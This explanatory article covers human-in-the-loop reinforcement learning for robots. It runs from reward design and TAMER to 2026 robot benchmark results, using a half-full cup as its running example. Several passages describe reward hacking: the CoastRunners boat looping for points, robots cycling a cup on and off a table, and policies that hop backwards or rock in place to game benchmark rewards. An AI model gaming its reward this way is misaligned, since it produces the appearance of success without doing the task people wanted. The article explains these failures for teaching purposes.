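# Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning for robot tasks that people still do better

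## What is human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score, called the reward. In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, a person provides part of what the agent learns from, for example by approving of what it did or by taking over its controls. Robotics researchers use it mostly for tasks where success is easy to recognise but hard to define.

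Clearing a table is one task that people still do better than robots. A robot that has stacked the plates may come to a half-full cup whose owner is out of the room. The owner may have finished with it or may be coming back for the rest. The robot can't tell which from the camera image, and no formula can determine the right choice, because it depends on the person and the time of day. But the owner can tell at once whether the robot chose well after seeing what it did with the cup.

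### States, actions and returns

Researchers usually describe a problem like this as a Markov decision process. It has five parts, which Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, set out as follows:

- a set of states S (here, where the cup, the plates and the robot's arm are);
- a set of actions A (carry the cup to the sink, or leave it);
- a transition function, giving the probability Pr(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′;
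- a reward function R(s, a);
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count now.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The robot rarely sees the whole state, which includes things no camera shows, such as whether the owner has finished.

A policy π is the rule by which the robot picks an action, written as a probability π(s, a) for each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from now on: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The value function V(s) is the return to expect from state s under the current policy, and Q(s, a) is the return to expect after taking action a first. The advantage A(s, a) is the difference between the two:

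Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ Pr(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = Σₐ π(s, a) Q(s, a)

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

In the cup example, suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the robot receives two kinds of reward. The first is an environment reward, which a program computes automatically. Here the program uses a camera to count the items on the table and adds 1 whenever one leaves it. The second is a human reward, the score the owner gives after seeing the result one step later. If the owner still wanted the drink, carrying the cup off earns 1 now and −5 a step later, a return of 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.5. Leaving it earns 0 and then 2, a return of 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. An untrained policy that picks each action half the time has a value of −0.85, so the advantage of leaving the cup is 1.8 − (−0.85) = 2.65.

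If the owner had finished, carrying the cup off would score 1 and then 2, for a return of 2.8, and leaving it would score 0 and then −1, for a return of −0.9. The advantage of leaving it would drop to −1.85, even though the camera image might be the same. The item count alone gives 1 for carrying and 0 for leaving whether or not the owner has finished, so a robot that learned only from the count would take every cup.

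### Learning from the scores

Many of the methods that combine human and environment rewards are actor-critic methods, which train an actor (the policy) alongside a critic (an estimate of the value function). After each step, the method computes the temporal-difference error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the new estimate of the state's value minus the old one. Suppose the critic's estimate is −0.85 for the cup's situation and −5 for the moment before an angry owner's verdict. The robot carries the cup off and receives 1, so δ = 1 + 0.9 × (−5) + 0.85 = −2.65, which equals the advantage of that action. The method adds a fraction of δ to both the critic's estimate and the actor's weight on carrying, which lowers both. If each action's probability is proportional to e raised to its weight, both actions' weights start at zero and the fraction is 0.1, this step cuts the chance of carrying the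 cup off from 50% to about 43%.

On a physical robot every step costs time and wear, and it is wasteful to learn from it once and throw it away. Off-policy methods can learn about one policy from actions that another policy, or a person, chose. The textbook case is Q-learning, which updates its estimate like this:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate. The maximum is the value of the best next action, regardless of what the robot actually did next, so the update works whether the robot or a person was acting. The robot can therefore keep each transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer and train on random batches from it many times. A person's demonstrations can go into the same buffer. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) identifies costly data collection and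 safety risks as the main obstacles to learning with real robots, and credits replay of human takeovers with strong results on dexterous tasks. *OHP-RL* (2026) describes one such system that also makes many updates for each new piece of data.

### Planners, policies and vision-language-action models

A learned policy turns what the robot observes into its next action. A planner looks ahead before the robot moves and returns a sequence of actions, subgoals or a path. To clear the table, a planner might return "plates, cup, wipe", while a policy closes the robot's fingers round the cup's handle and corrects the grip when the cup slips. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by what they output rather than how they are built, since one network can do both jobs.

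Some planners search with a world model, a learned predictor of what each action will lead to. They try many candidate sequences of H actions in the model, score each by the sum of its predicted discounted rewards plus γᴴ times the estimated value of its final state, and pick the best. Gao and colleagues point out that this search favours sequences whose return the model overestimates. Other planners search over symbols and check each step against geometry. They can guarantee a feasible plan, but only relative to the actions, conditions and shapes that someone specified by hand. For example, a planner with no symbol for whether an item is still wanted can produce a feasible plan to take it to the sink while someone still wants it.

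A vision-language-action model is a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines these models as ones that generate control commands directly, which excludes systems that only pick a skill from a fixed set. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), engineers start with a network that has learned from images and text on the web, then train it further on robot data, such as the roughly 10,000 hours of teleoperation (a person steering the robot through a device) used to train π₀. At each moment the network receives the images, the instruction and usually the robot's joint positions. Most recent models for handling objects return several future actions at once.

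Most of these models use only their current observations. If the owner took a sip two minutes ago and left, the model has no record of it. Some designs add a memory. Others combine a planner and a policy in one system, with a slower model giving the policy subtasks in words. Google's general models Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from October and November 2026, fall outside the definition because, as Kadam and Parsa note, they control robot arms by planning the task and writing and running control code.

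### Why hand-written rewards fail

These methods optimize whatever reward they receive. Someone has to write the reward for the cup task, usually in one of two ways.

One option is a sparse reward, which is 1 if the table is clear and the owner is content, and 0 otherwise. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) notes that such yes-or-no signals are common on real robots because they are simple and stable. However, they give no guidance before the first success. If clearing the table takes ten correct choices in a row with four options at each, a robot that acts at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. At one attempt a minute, a single success would take about two years. Someone also has to judge whether the owner is content.

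The other way is a dense reward, which gives points for progress, such as a set number for reaching a cup and another for lifting it. Designers mostly set these amounts by trial and error. Knox and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, asked researchers who had trained driving programs how they chose their rewards, and all eight teams that described their process had tuned them until the result looked right. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, add that hand-made dense rewards take a lot of work to design and break easily when the scene or the objects change.

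Worse, an agent can collect the points without doing the task. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes the best-known case, in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the route and not for progress round the course. The agent got stuck in a loop of collecting points and never learned to finish the race. The same can happen in the table example. Suppose a robot earns 1 each time a cup leaves the table, and can carry a cup off or bring it back in one step. Alternating between the two forever gives a return of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … ≈ 5.26, while clearing the cup once gives 1.

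Potential-based shaping is a known fix for this problem. The designer picks a score φ for each situation, such as −1 while the cup is on the table and 0 once it is gone, and adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the underlying reward at every step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, carrying the cup off now earns 1 and putting it back loses 0.9. The discounted total is 1 whether the robot clears the cup once, repeats the loop endlessly, or leaves the cup alone and earns 0.1 a step for ever. As *Beyond Pixels* (2026) explains, shaping of this form can speed up learning and never changes which policy is best. This also means that the bonus favours neither the sink nor the table, so the underlying reward still has to determine whether the cup should go.

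Rewards designed by automated methods typically far surpass human-written ones, but policies trained on them can score highly while behaving strangely. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program and the University of Edinburgh, compares six such methods. In most of them, a language model writes reward code, trains a policy on it and revises the code. Two of the researchers watched and rated the resulting policies. On simulated humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 learned policies passed 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two simple scripts reached similar scores, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking in place. In a simulated care task, a policy scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.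 Two raters are few, but that much force is clearly wrong even without a larger panel.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, trace the problem to designers writing rewards that work in the scenes they have in mind, when the robot will also meet others. For example, a designer picturing the end of a dinner party might sensibly give the robot a point for every item removed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, interpret it in light of the scenes the designer had in mind, and act cautiously in others. The robot would then hesitate at the cup, but it would still have no information about what this owner wants.

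### What a person can contribute

In a broad sense, all reinforcement learning is human-in-the-loop. Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, argues that reward alone is not enough to produce complex behaviour, because the reward has to come from somewhere, and at present people write it. People also choose the problem, define the states and actions, and decide when the agent is fit for use. The argument is right, but most researchers use the term more narrowly. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, divide a project into development, learning, evaluation and deployment, with people involved in all four. The narrower sense applies mainly to the learning phase, in which a person who knows the task gives evaluative feedback, advises on actions, states preferences or demonstrates what to do.

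*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and sorts human input along nine dimensions. Several matter for the cup. The person may evaluate what the robot did, instruct it in what to do, or describe what matters in general. The input may concern one attempt or compare two, and it may cover a single action or a whole evening's clearing up. The person may offer input unprompted or in answer to a question from the robot. The table below applies these distinctions to the forms of input common in robotics.

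| Form of input | With the cup | What the robot can learn from it | What it costs the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative feedback | "Bad" as the robot lifts the cup | Whether the latest action was right, but not what would have been better | A word or a button press, and steady watching |
| Preference comparison | A choice between two recorded attempts | Which attempt was better, but not by how much | Time to watch both; little skill |
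| Success label | "Yes" or "no" once the table is done | Whether the attempt succeeded, but not which step decided it | One judgement per attempt |
| Demonstration | The owner clears the table by steering the robot | A full sequence of good actions | Skill, equipment and the time to do the whole task |
| Intervention | The owner takes the controls as the gripper nears the cup, then hands them back | Where the robot was going wrong, and what to do there instead | Constant attention and the skill to steer |
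| Language | "Leave any cup that still has something in it" | A rule for cases it has not met, if a program interprets the words correctly | Little time, but some thought about wording |

Human input has to become something an algorithm can use. Metz and colleagues describe this as translating a raw measurement, such as a button press or a sentence, into a target, which is the behaviour the person meant, and a number for how good that behaviour was. Either can be wrong. If the owner calls out "no" as the robot carries a cup past the sink, the target might be the last half-second of movement or the decision to pick up the cup ten seconds earlier. The number can be skewed because, according to Retzlaff and colleagues, human trainers tend to give more praise than blame.

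Human input can enter the learning process at different points. Reward shaping adds it to the reward. Policy shaping uses it to change the robot's choice of action directly. This doesn't need a well-designed reward, but it assumes that the trainer knows a nearly optimal way to do the task. A third option combines a value function built from human advice with the robot's own value function.

Sometimes the person cannot see what matters. An owner can see what happened to a cup, for example, but not how hard the gripper squeezed it. In the reward-design study above, human ratings of whether a task was complete agreed well with the benchmark on tabletop jobs such as pressing a button (a correlation of 0.78) but poorly on simulated care tasks (0.36), where success depends partly on contact forces that do not show on video. Part of that gap may come from flaws in the benchmark, since policies easily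 gamed its rewards.

The feedback that is easiest to give is also not always the most useful. Metz and colleagues rate answering a robot's questions as less effort than volunteering feedback, because volunteers must find the right moment themselves. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared the two in virtual reality, with a robot moving near people. Volunteered feedback matched how safe participants felt more closely than requested feedback did. This is one experiment on one kind of judgement, but it suggests that a robot that asks only at fixed moments will miss some of what bothers its owner.

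According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most robotics studies of learning from human preferences generate the preferences with an existing reward function, because asking people is expensive. Such a study can show that an algorithm recovers a reward from comparisons, but only for tasks that already have a reward function, which excludes the half-full cup.

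## At which tasks are robots still worse than people?

Robots are still worse than the owner of a half-full cup at carrying it without spilling and at telling whether it should go to the sink at all. In autumn 2026 robots caught up with people on many carrying and placing tasks, though how far depends on what testers measure and which people they compare the robots with.

### How to measure the gap

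The usual measure is the success rate, the share of attempts that end with the task done. It leaves out time and money. A robot that takes ten minutes to stack two blocks can still score 100%, though a person does the same job in seconds. Failed attempts also have to be paid for. If they cost as much as successful ones, then:

cost per completed task = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, put the cost of running OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot at about $5 per attempt. Dividing that by the success rate gives the average cost of a completed task, which would be about $5.60 at a 90% success rate and $50 at 10%. Dividing the time per attempt by the success rate gives the average time per completed task.

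Reliability matters most over long runs. A robot that moves 300 items an hour and gets 98% of them right still fails six times an hour, so someone has to stay nearby. PhAIL, a leaderboard from Positronic Robotics, measures this on real robots that move items from one bin to another. It reports units per hour and the mean time between failures or assists (Hernández Dalas, 2026, *PhAIL ranks top robotics foundation models on real hardware*). Errors also compound within a single task. If each of ten steps works 95% of the time, all ten work only about 60% of the time.

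A robot can be compared with people doing the task by hand or with people teleoperating the same robot. Teleoperation is slow because the operator works through a joystick or a second arm, feels little or nothing, and usually has a two-fingered gripper instead of a hand. Suppose a person moves 1,000 items an hour by hand and 250 by teleoperation, and a robot moves 300 on its own. The robot is 20% faster than the teleoperator but only 30% as fast as the person working by hand. Some robots that learn from human takeovers beat their teleoperators, which shows that the policy uses the hardware well, but someone deciding whether to buy the robot needs the comparison with work done by hand.

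Most of the scores below measure how much of a task the robot completed. A robot that scores 100% did everything the tester asked, but it may still have done the task worse than a person would.

### The tests of autumn 2026

The broadest test is *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (Cai, Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2026), by a team led by the Chinese company SenseTime. The team ran GPT-6 Astra on twelve simulated benchmarks and eight physical robots. In simulation, the model could usually study recorded demonstrations beforehand and write itself notes and code, and on most benchmarks it could take up to ten times the normal number of steps. With both kinds of help, it completed 100% of attempts on LIBERO-Long++ and 98.9% on LIBERO-Ultra-Long, two benchmarks that string many skills together, and 81.9% on RoboDojo, a set of 42 tasks for a two-armed robot. With the normal number of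 steps, its RoboDojo score was about 28%.

Household chores went less well, and here the time limit allows a rough comparison with teleoperation. In the BEHAVIOR benchmark, the limit for each chore is one and a half times the average length of the demonstrations, in which people controlled the simulated robot. GPT-6 Astra finished 37 of 100 chores within that limit. The simulator paused while the model was thinking, so this result overstates how well it would do in real time.

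On the physical robots there were no demonstrations, and the limit was on real time, normally an hour. A person judged each result.

| Task on a physical robot | Successes | Time per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks in a box (one arm) | 6 of 6 | 7–11 minutes |
| Nest containers in a bowl (one arm) | 3 of 3 | 15–24 minutes |
| Fold clothes (AgileX arm) | 3 of 3 | 32–60 minutes |
| Fold a garment in a set order (Franka arm) | 2 of 4 | 10–15 minutes |
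| Put a plug into a socket (three different arms) | 0 of 11 | 7–37 minutes |
| Drive to an object or person (wheeled robot) | 9 of 23 | under 9 minutes |
| Pick up a toy and drop it (humanoid) | 2 of 3 | over an hour when successful |

Across all the platforms, picking up and placing rigid objects worked in 17 of 18 trials. These samples are small. Even if the true success rate with the plug were 24%, eleven failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty. But a separate set of trials showed the same pattern. According to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese technology press article, GPT-6 Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in 2 of 20.

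The testing company Artificial Analysis had language models control a physical robot arm in October (AA-Robotics v0.1) and a simulated humanoid in November (AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1). Its *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes the November test. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested on ten new scenes per task. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, scored highest, with 71.0 out of 100 including partial credit. It fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

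The average doesn't show how sharply results differed between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without moving a package. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got a total of five dishes into the rack, and none finished an episode with even one item of laundry in the washing machine.

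RoboColiseum, another simulated test, compared four general models with specialised robot policies. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, also from the Chinese technology press, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a total of 76.28% and GPT-6 Astra 75.99%, a gap too small to mean much. The general models scored far above the specialised policies on following instructions and spatial understanding. But all four scored below a specialised policy called Paimon on general manipulation, which includes opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves.

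In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson posted the "Humanoid Olympic Games", a set of fifteen chores for robots that he demonstrated himself, such as opening a door with a round knob or hanging up a dress shirt. He expected robots to need years to complete them. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months. This shows that a robot can do those 11 chores, but completing a challenge takes only one good run, so the count doesn't show how often the robot fails or how its speed compares with Holson's.

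### How quickly the results date

Any list of robot failures from autumn 2026 may be out of date within weeks. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many benchmarks into one index, which gives the odds that the best current policy outscores π₀, the leading policy of October 2024, on the same benchmark. The odds doubled about every five months for two years, then about every five weeks from September 2026. By late November they were about 100 to 1.

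Robots made no measurable progress on precision tasks from August 2025 to August 2026, but the best policy's odds of success on them then rose 21-fold in three months. Playground has also followed five benchmarks since January 2025. At the start of those three months, the leading policy had a success rate of 80% or more on a quarter of their tasks, and by the end it had reached that level on 43%.

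Playground sells evaluations of robot models, so it gains when developers think the field is changing too fast to follow without them. Yet by its own figures, the best language model completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks on the physical robots of a benchmark called RoboDojo-RC. Counting failed attempts, each success takes about half an hour and costs about $115 in model fees. Playground projects that if the recent pace holds for a year, the model will complete nine in ten, and each success will take about 3 minutes and cost about $12. By the formula above, a higher success rate alone would bring the time and cost down this far, because a single attempt already takes about 3 minutes and costs about $12. The projection extends a three-month trend over a year, so it is best read as a scenario in which the trend continues. At the slower two-year pace, the model would finish about a quarter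 of those tasks.

The plug trials used GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. A newer model might do better with the plug.

### Where robots fail

Robots do worst at tasks that require contact and precision, such as fitting parts together or handling material that bends. In the simulated RoboDojo benchmark, GPT-6 Astra plugged in a charger in all five attempts when given ten times the normal number of steps, but in physical trials the plug never went in. One reason is that a simulated arm can miss without consequence, whereas a physical arm that misses the socket tends to collide with it, triggering a protective stop that ends the trial. Thin cloth causes similar trouble because a gripper reaching for it easily touches the table.

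Poor visibility is another reason. Cai and colleagues found that the robot's cameras showed the pins and the socket poorly. In a related task, a one-armed robot holding a flower could not see the mouth of the vase below and dropped the flower beside it. A two-armed robot succeeded after the model pointed the free arm's camera at the vase. People rarely do this when they record demonstrations, because they watch the scene with their own eyes.

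Robots can also make the right decision but act on it too late. Cai and colleagues built a simulated apartment whose clock keeps running while the model thinks, and had GPT-6 Astra fry an egg there. The model watched through the robot's camera and correctly decided to turn the burner off once the egg had set. It took eight seconds to reach that decision, and it didn't turn the burner off until about 90 seconds after the egg had set. By then the egg was charred.

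Most simulated scores don't count the time a model spends computing. The standard limits in RoboDojo allow 8 to 76 seconds of robot movement, but the model spent an average of 55 minutes computing those movements. On the physical humanoid, GPT-6 Astra spent about 90% of each run computing. 机器之心 reports that when it tried to control a four-legged robot's walk directly, at 50 commands a second, it was too slow and lasted five seconds.

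Robots have become much better at remembering what happened earlier in a long task. RoboMME is a benchmark of tasks that a robot cannot do from the current image alone, such as finding an object that has gone out of sight or repeating steps in the order they were demonstrated. Le Fil Robotique's *Astra peut-il résoudre RoboMME sans exploser le budget ?* (2026) describes a system that succeeds in 79% of episodes, 35 percentage points more than the best earlier system without privileged information. GPT-6 Astra looks through stored images and picks the next subgoal, a vision-language-action model carries it out, and a small third model checks whether the subgoal is complete. An episode takes 81 seconds and fewer than four calls to GPT-6 Astra on average.

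RoboColiseum also tested GPT-6 Astra without a record of its past actions. With the record, the model had put a block into a box in all four layouts tested. Without it, the model succeeded in two. In the other two, it picked up the block and then repeated the same failed placement.

Robots still have trouble keeping track of whether their earlier work is intact. In one RoboDojo episode, GPT-6 Astra put a laptop away and hung a pair of headphones on their stand. It then went back to adjust one earcup, pulled the headphones off and ran out of steps before it could hang them up again. A wheeled robot sometimes forgot that it had already reached its goal.

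How well a robot follows ambiguous instructions depends on what the person leaves unsaid. General models handle stated details well. A two-armed robot controlled by GPT-6 Astra put batteries on "their nearest plates" and built a pyramid of towels with three at the bottom, two in the middle and one on top. In Toropov's harder test of choosing the right object, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 30% for conventional control software.

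Robots are still worse than people at meeting requirements that nobody states. In the simulated apartment, the robot opened the refrigerator to put the milk away, then started carrying fruit to the table and left the door open for nearly eight minutes. While moving a book to tidy a desk, it knocked other things onto the floor with its arm. Most people would know without being told not to knock things off a desk while tidying it.

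A robot can also follow an instruction too readily. Robocurve, a company that builds robot benchmarks, gave five hazardous orders to three AI policies controlling real two-armed robots. The 300 trials produced 22 explicit refusals, 20 of them from one model on one task (Popular AI, 2026, *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*).

Finally, these tests hardly measure how well robots satisfy an owner's taste. Benchmarks favour tasks with a checkable answer, and taste has none that holds for everyone. The folding trials came closest, but Cai and colleagues had no shared standard for a good fold, so each operator decided. On the AgileX arm, a smaller, layered packet of cloth counted as a success even with wrinkles and uneven edges. An owner who wanted neater folds might have judged all three trials failures.

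When a task depends on one person's taste, the robot is worse than that person but not necessarily worse than other people. A stranger clearing the table, for example, would not know whether the cup's owner had finished with it, and might do no better than the robot.

### Judgement or execution?

RoboColiseum's results suggest that general models understand the instruction and the layout of the room but then mishandle the door. The case for human feedback looks weaker for such models than for robots that already move well and mainly lack judgement. But a low score for manipulation does not show why the robot failed. A better test is to give the robot the right answer. If it then succeeds, it lacked judgement, or at least knowledge, and if it still fails, it could not carry out the task.

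In one of RoboColiseum's examples, a robot failed because of poor judgement rather than poor movement. The model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly and could not lift it. When the testers added a hint to hold the pot by its handles, the robot lifted it steadily with both hands.

A trial with five-fingered hands had the opposite result. GPT-6 Astra wrote its own code to grasp a toy and failed in all three attempts, then failed again in a further attempt with a human hint. With a grasping script written by a person, it succeeded in all three attempts. The model correctly identified which toy to pick up and what counted as holding it, but its own code did not produce the finger movements needed to grasp it.

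The strongest evidence that execution is a weakness comes from the BEHAVIOR chores. GPT-6 Astra completed 1% of them when it had to specify the angle of every joint in the arms, and 37% when it could specify where each hand should go and leave the joint angles to a standard controller. Its knowledge of housework was the same in both cases. Toropov also found that performance depended on the robot's controls. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 25% of the time on the easier version of the object test when it could only choose from a menu of ready-made movements.

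Poor judgement does not fully explain other failures. The model judged the egg correctly but too late to keep it from charring, so judging eggs more accurately would not have helped. The failure with the plug was partly poor judgement, because the model picked it up without checking whether that grip would allow insertion, and partly the problems of sight and contact that followed, which are described above.

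Even the best general models are still poor at judging their own results. In a task of hanging mugs on pegs, GPT-6 Astra concluded that the mug was hanging because the handle overlapped the peg in the camera image, but the mug ended up on the table. In a jigsaw task, it reported that the four pieces formed the required rectangle. When the episode did not end, it tried to fix the pieces and pulled them apart.

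Cai and colleagues added a second agent to assess the outcome of each action, and success on RoboDojo rose from 15.6% to 24.7%. Adding a planning agent instead raised it to 19.4%, and adding one to carry out movements left it roughly unchanged at 15.3%. Each figure comes from 126 episodes, so the nine-point gain from the assessing agent is suggestive, and the smaller differences could be chance.

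It was fair to say that robots running specialised policies mainly lacked judgement, but this is only partly true of robots running general models. These have much of the judgement that people can put into words, such as which plate is nearest. They are still poor at detecting whether an action worked, handling duties nobody has mentioned and deciding when to refuse, and they need to be told what a particular owner wants on a given night. They also have great difficulty physically carrying out tasks.

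Human feedback remains just as useful, because in reinforcement learning the person only has to score the result, and the algorithm searches for movements that earn a higher score. The person's scores can therefore improve the robot's execution as well as its judgement.

### Doing a task and judging it

People can be better than robots at doing a task, at judging whether it went well, or at both. To supply a reward, they only need to be better at judging, even if they can't do the task themselves.

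People often have only one of the two advantages. A robot might clear plates faster than any teleoperator, but the owner would still be the better judge of the cup. A nurse may be much better than a robot at scratching a patient's itch, but a poor judge of the robot on video, which doesn't show contact forces. Some tasks don't need a human judge at all, such as adding on an abacus, where a program can check the sum.

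Programs are worse at judging the results of household tasks. In BEHAVIOR's bacon-cooking task, the automatic check counts bacon as cooked once it has exceeded a certain temperature, so burnt bacon passes. In another benchmark, the robot must place three condiments in a box, and the check fails any attempt that leaves the soy sauce or vinegar lying down, though the instruction doesn't include this requirement. Cai and colleagues had people judge every physical trial rather than accept the model's own report that it had finished.

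Trained models that classify attempts as successes or failures from images are not yet a good substitute for people on tasks that involve close contact. Cai and colleagues cite a test in which such models reached at most 60% balanced accuracy on assembly, where guessing gives 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model classifies correctly.

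A short calculation shows how little a robot can learn from a judge like that. Suppose the automatic judge is right about 60% of successes and 60% of failures. It approves 60% of good attempts and 40% of bad ones, a gap of 0.2. A person who is right 95% of the time approves 95% and 5%, a gap of 0.9. The number of attempts needed to tell a movement that works from one that doesn't grows roughly in proportion to p(1 − p) ÷ gap², where p is the judge's accuracy:

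- for the automatic judge, 0.24 ÷ 0.04 = 6;
- for the person, 0.0475 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 0.059.

The robot would need about a hundred times as many attempts with the automatic judge. The 95% is hypothetical, and the calculation assumes the judge's mistakes are random. If the judge always accepts a mug that only overlaps its peg in the picture, more attempts will not help.

The person's judgement also has to distinguish better attempts from worse ones among those the robot makes. Someone who watched the eleven plug trials and answered only "yes" or "no" would have said "no" eleven times, which gives a learning algorithm no basis for ranking the attempts. The same person might well have seen which attempt came closest to the socket.

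## How can a person's approval or disapproval serve as a reward?

A person watching a robot fail to insert a plug can score each movement as it happens, marking it "good" if the plug nears the socket and "bad" if it drifts away. Failed attempts then get different totals, so a learning algorithm can tell the near misses from the rest. Two buttons are enough to give these scores, but deciding how to interpret them is harder. An algorithm can treat praise as a reward to accumulate, as a label on the latest action, or as a sign that the robot did better than usual, and this choice can determine whether the robot ever finishes the task.

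### Adding the scores to the environment reward

The simplest method adds the person's score to the environment reward at every step and has an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximise the return. Suppose a robot is two steps from a cup. The trainer gives +1 for each step towards it and −0.5 for each step away, the discount factor is 0.9, and the environment reward is zero. The robot can go straight to the cup, which ends the task, or step forward and back for ever:

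finishing: 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9

looping: 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9² × 1 − 0.9³ × 0.5 + … = 0.55 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 2.9

The loop earns more than finishing, so a robot that maximises the return never reaches the cup. Adding an environment reward of 1 for reaching the cup doesn't help, because finishing then earns only 2.8, which is still less than the loop earns. Without that reward, the trainer would have to give each step back a penalty of more than 0.71, or the designer would have to lower the discount factor to about 0.8.

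Hand-written rewards can also create such loops, as in the boat-racing game, but human trainers are especially likely to because they tend to praise more than they punish ("reward positivity"). Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, added up the scores given by 46 people who had trained programs to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five gave more praise than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more praise even though their programs could not clear ten lines a game.

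Knox and Stone then tested an algorithm that adds up such scores. They used mountain car, a standard simulated task in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one. They built a model of each of 19 trainers to predict that trainer's scores, and had an agent learn from each model at various discount factors. With no discounting (γ = 1), all 19 agents ended with the worst possible performance. With γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. Yet at γ = 1 every agent collected more predicted praise per attempt than it did when it considered only the next score. Knox and Stone watched five of the γ = 1 agents, and all five were repeating a loop of movements.

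These trainers had originally taught agents that considered only the next score, and they might have scored differently if they had seen the loops. In a second experiment, 42 people recruited online each trained a simulated robot to cross a small maze, using one of five discount factors, and could see the effects of their scores. Success still fell as the discount factor rose. The trainers did adapt, and at discount factors of 0.99 and above, most gave more punishment than praise. One trainer at 0.9 reported that only the punishment key worked. Even so, about 87% of the trainers gave scores that added up to a positive total around at least one loop.

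One solution is to make the task never end, by returning the robot to the start each time it reaches the cup. Going straight to the cup then earns +1 at every step, for a return of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10, far more than the loop's 2.9. Knox and Stone found that performance on this version of the maze was generally high at every discount factor below 1. But they fed the scores to a planner that recalculated the value of all 30 squares about 40 times per step, which is impossible for a physical robot with countless states. When they used an algorithm that mostly updates states near the robot, as common algorithms do, performance fell, apparently because of reward positivity again.

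### Predicting the next score

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) avoids the loop by ignoring future scores. Knox and Stone (2009) argue in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that a trainer who calls an action good has already considered where it leads, so the algorithm doesn't need to do so again. The robot learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the score the trainer would give for action a in state s. It then takes the action with the highest predicted score, which amounts to using a discount factor of 0. In the cup example, the prediction is +1 for stepping forward and −0.5 for stepping back, so the robot reaches the cup in two steps.

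Ĥ, which predicts the trainer's score, can be any model that learns from examples. In the 2009 experiments it was a weighted sum of features describing the state and the action. When a score h arrives, the program calculates the error, h − Ĥ(s, a), and changes each weight by the error times that weight's feature times a small step size. If the trainer gives no score, the weights stay the same, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention. The robot usually doesn't need to try random actions, because if the trainer keeps punishing one action, the predicted score for that action falls until another action has a higher one.

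Human feedback also arrives late. People need at least 0.2 seconds to react, and by then a fast robot has started another action. In the mountain car task, where the program acted about every 0.15 seconds, Knox and Stone assumed that the person was scoring a moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds before the button press, with every moment in that window equally likely. Each action gets credit for the share of the window it occupied. An action that lasted from 0.45 to 0.3 seconds before the press gets 0.15 ÷ 0.4 = 37.5% of the credit. The next action gets 25%, because only 0.1 seconds of it fall inside the window.

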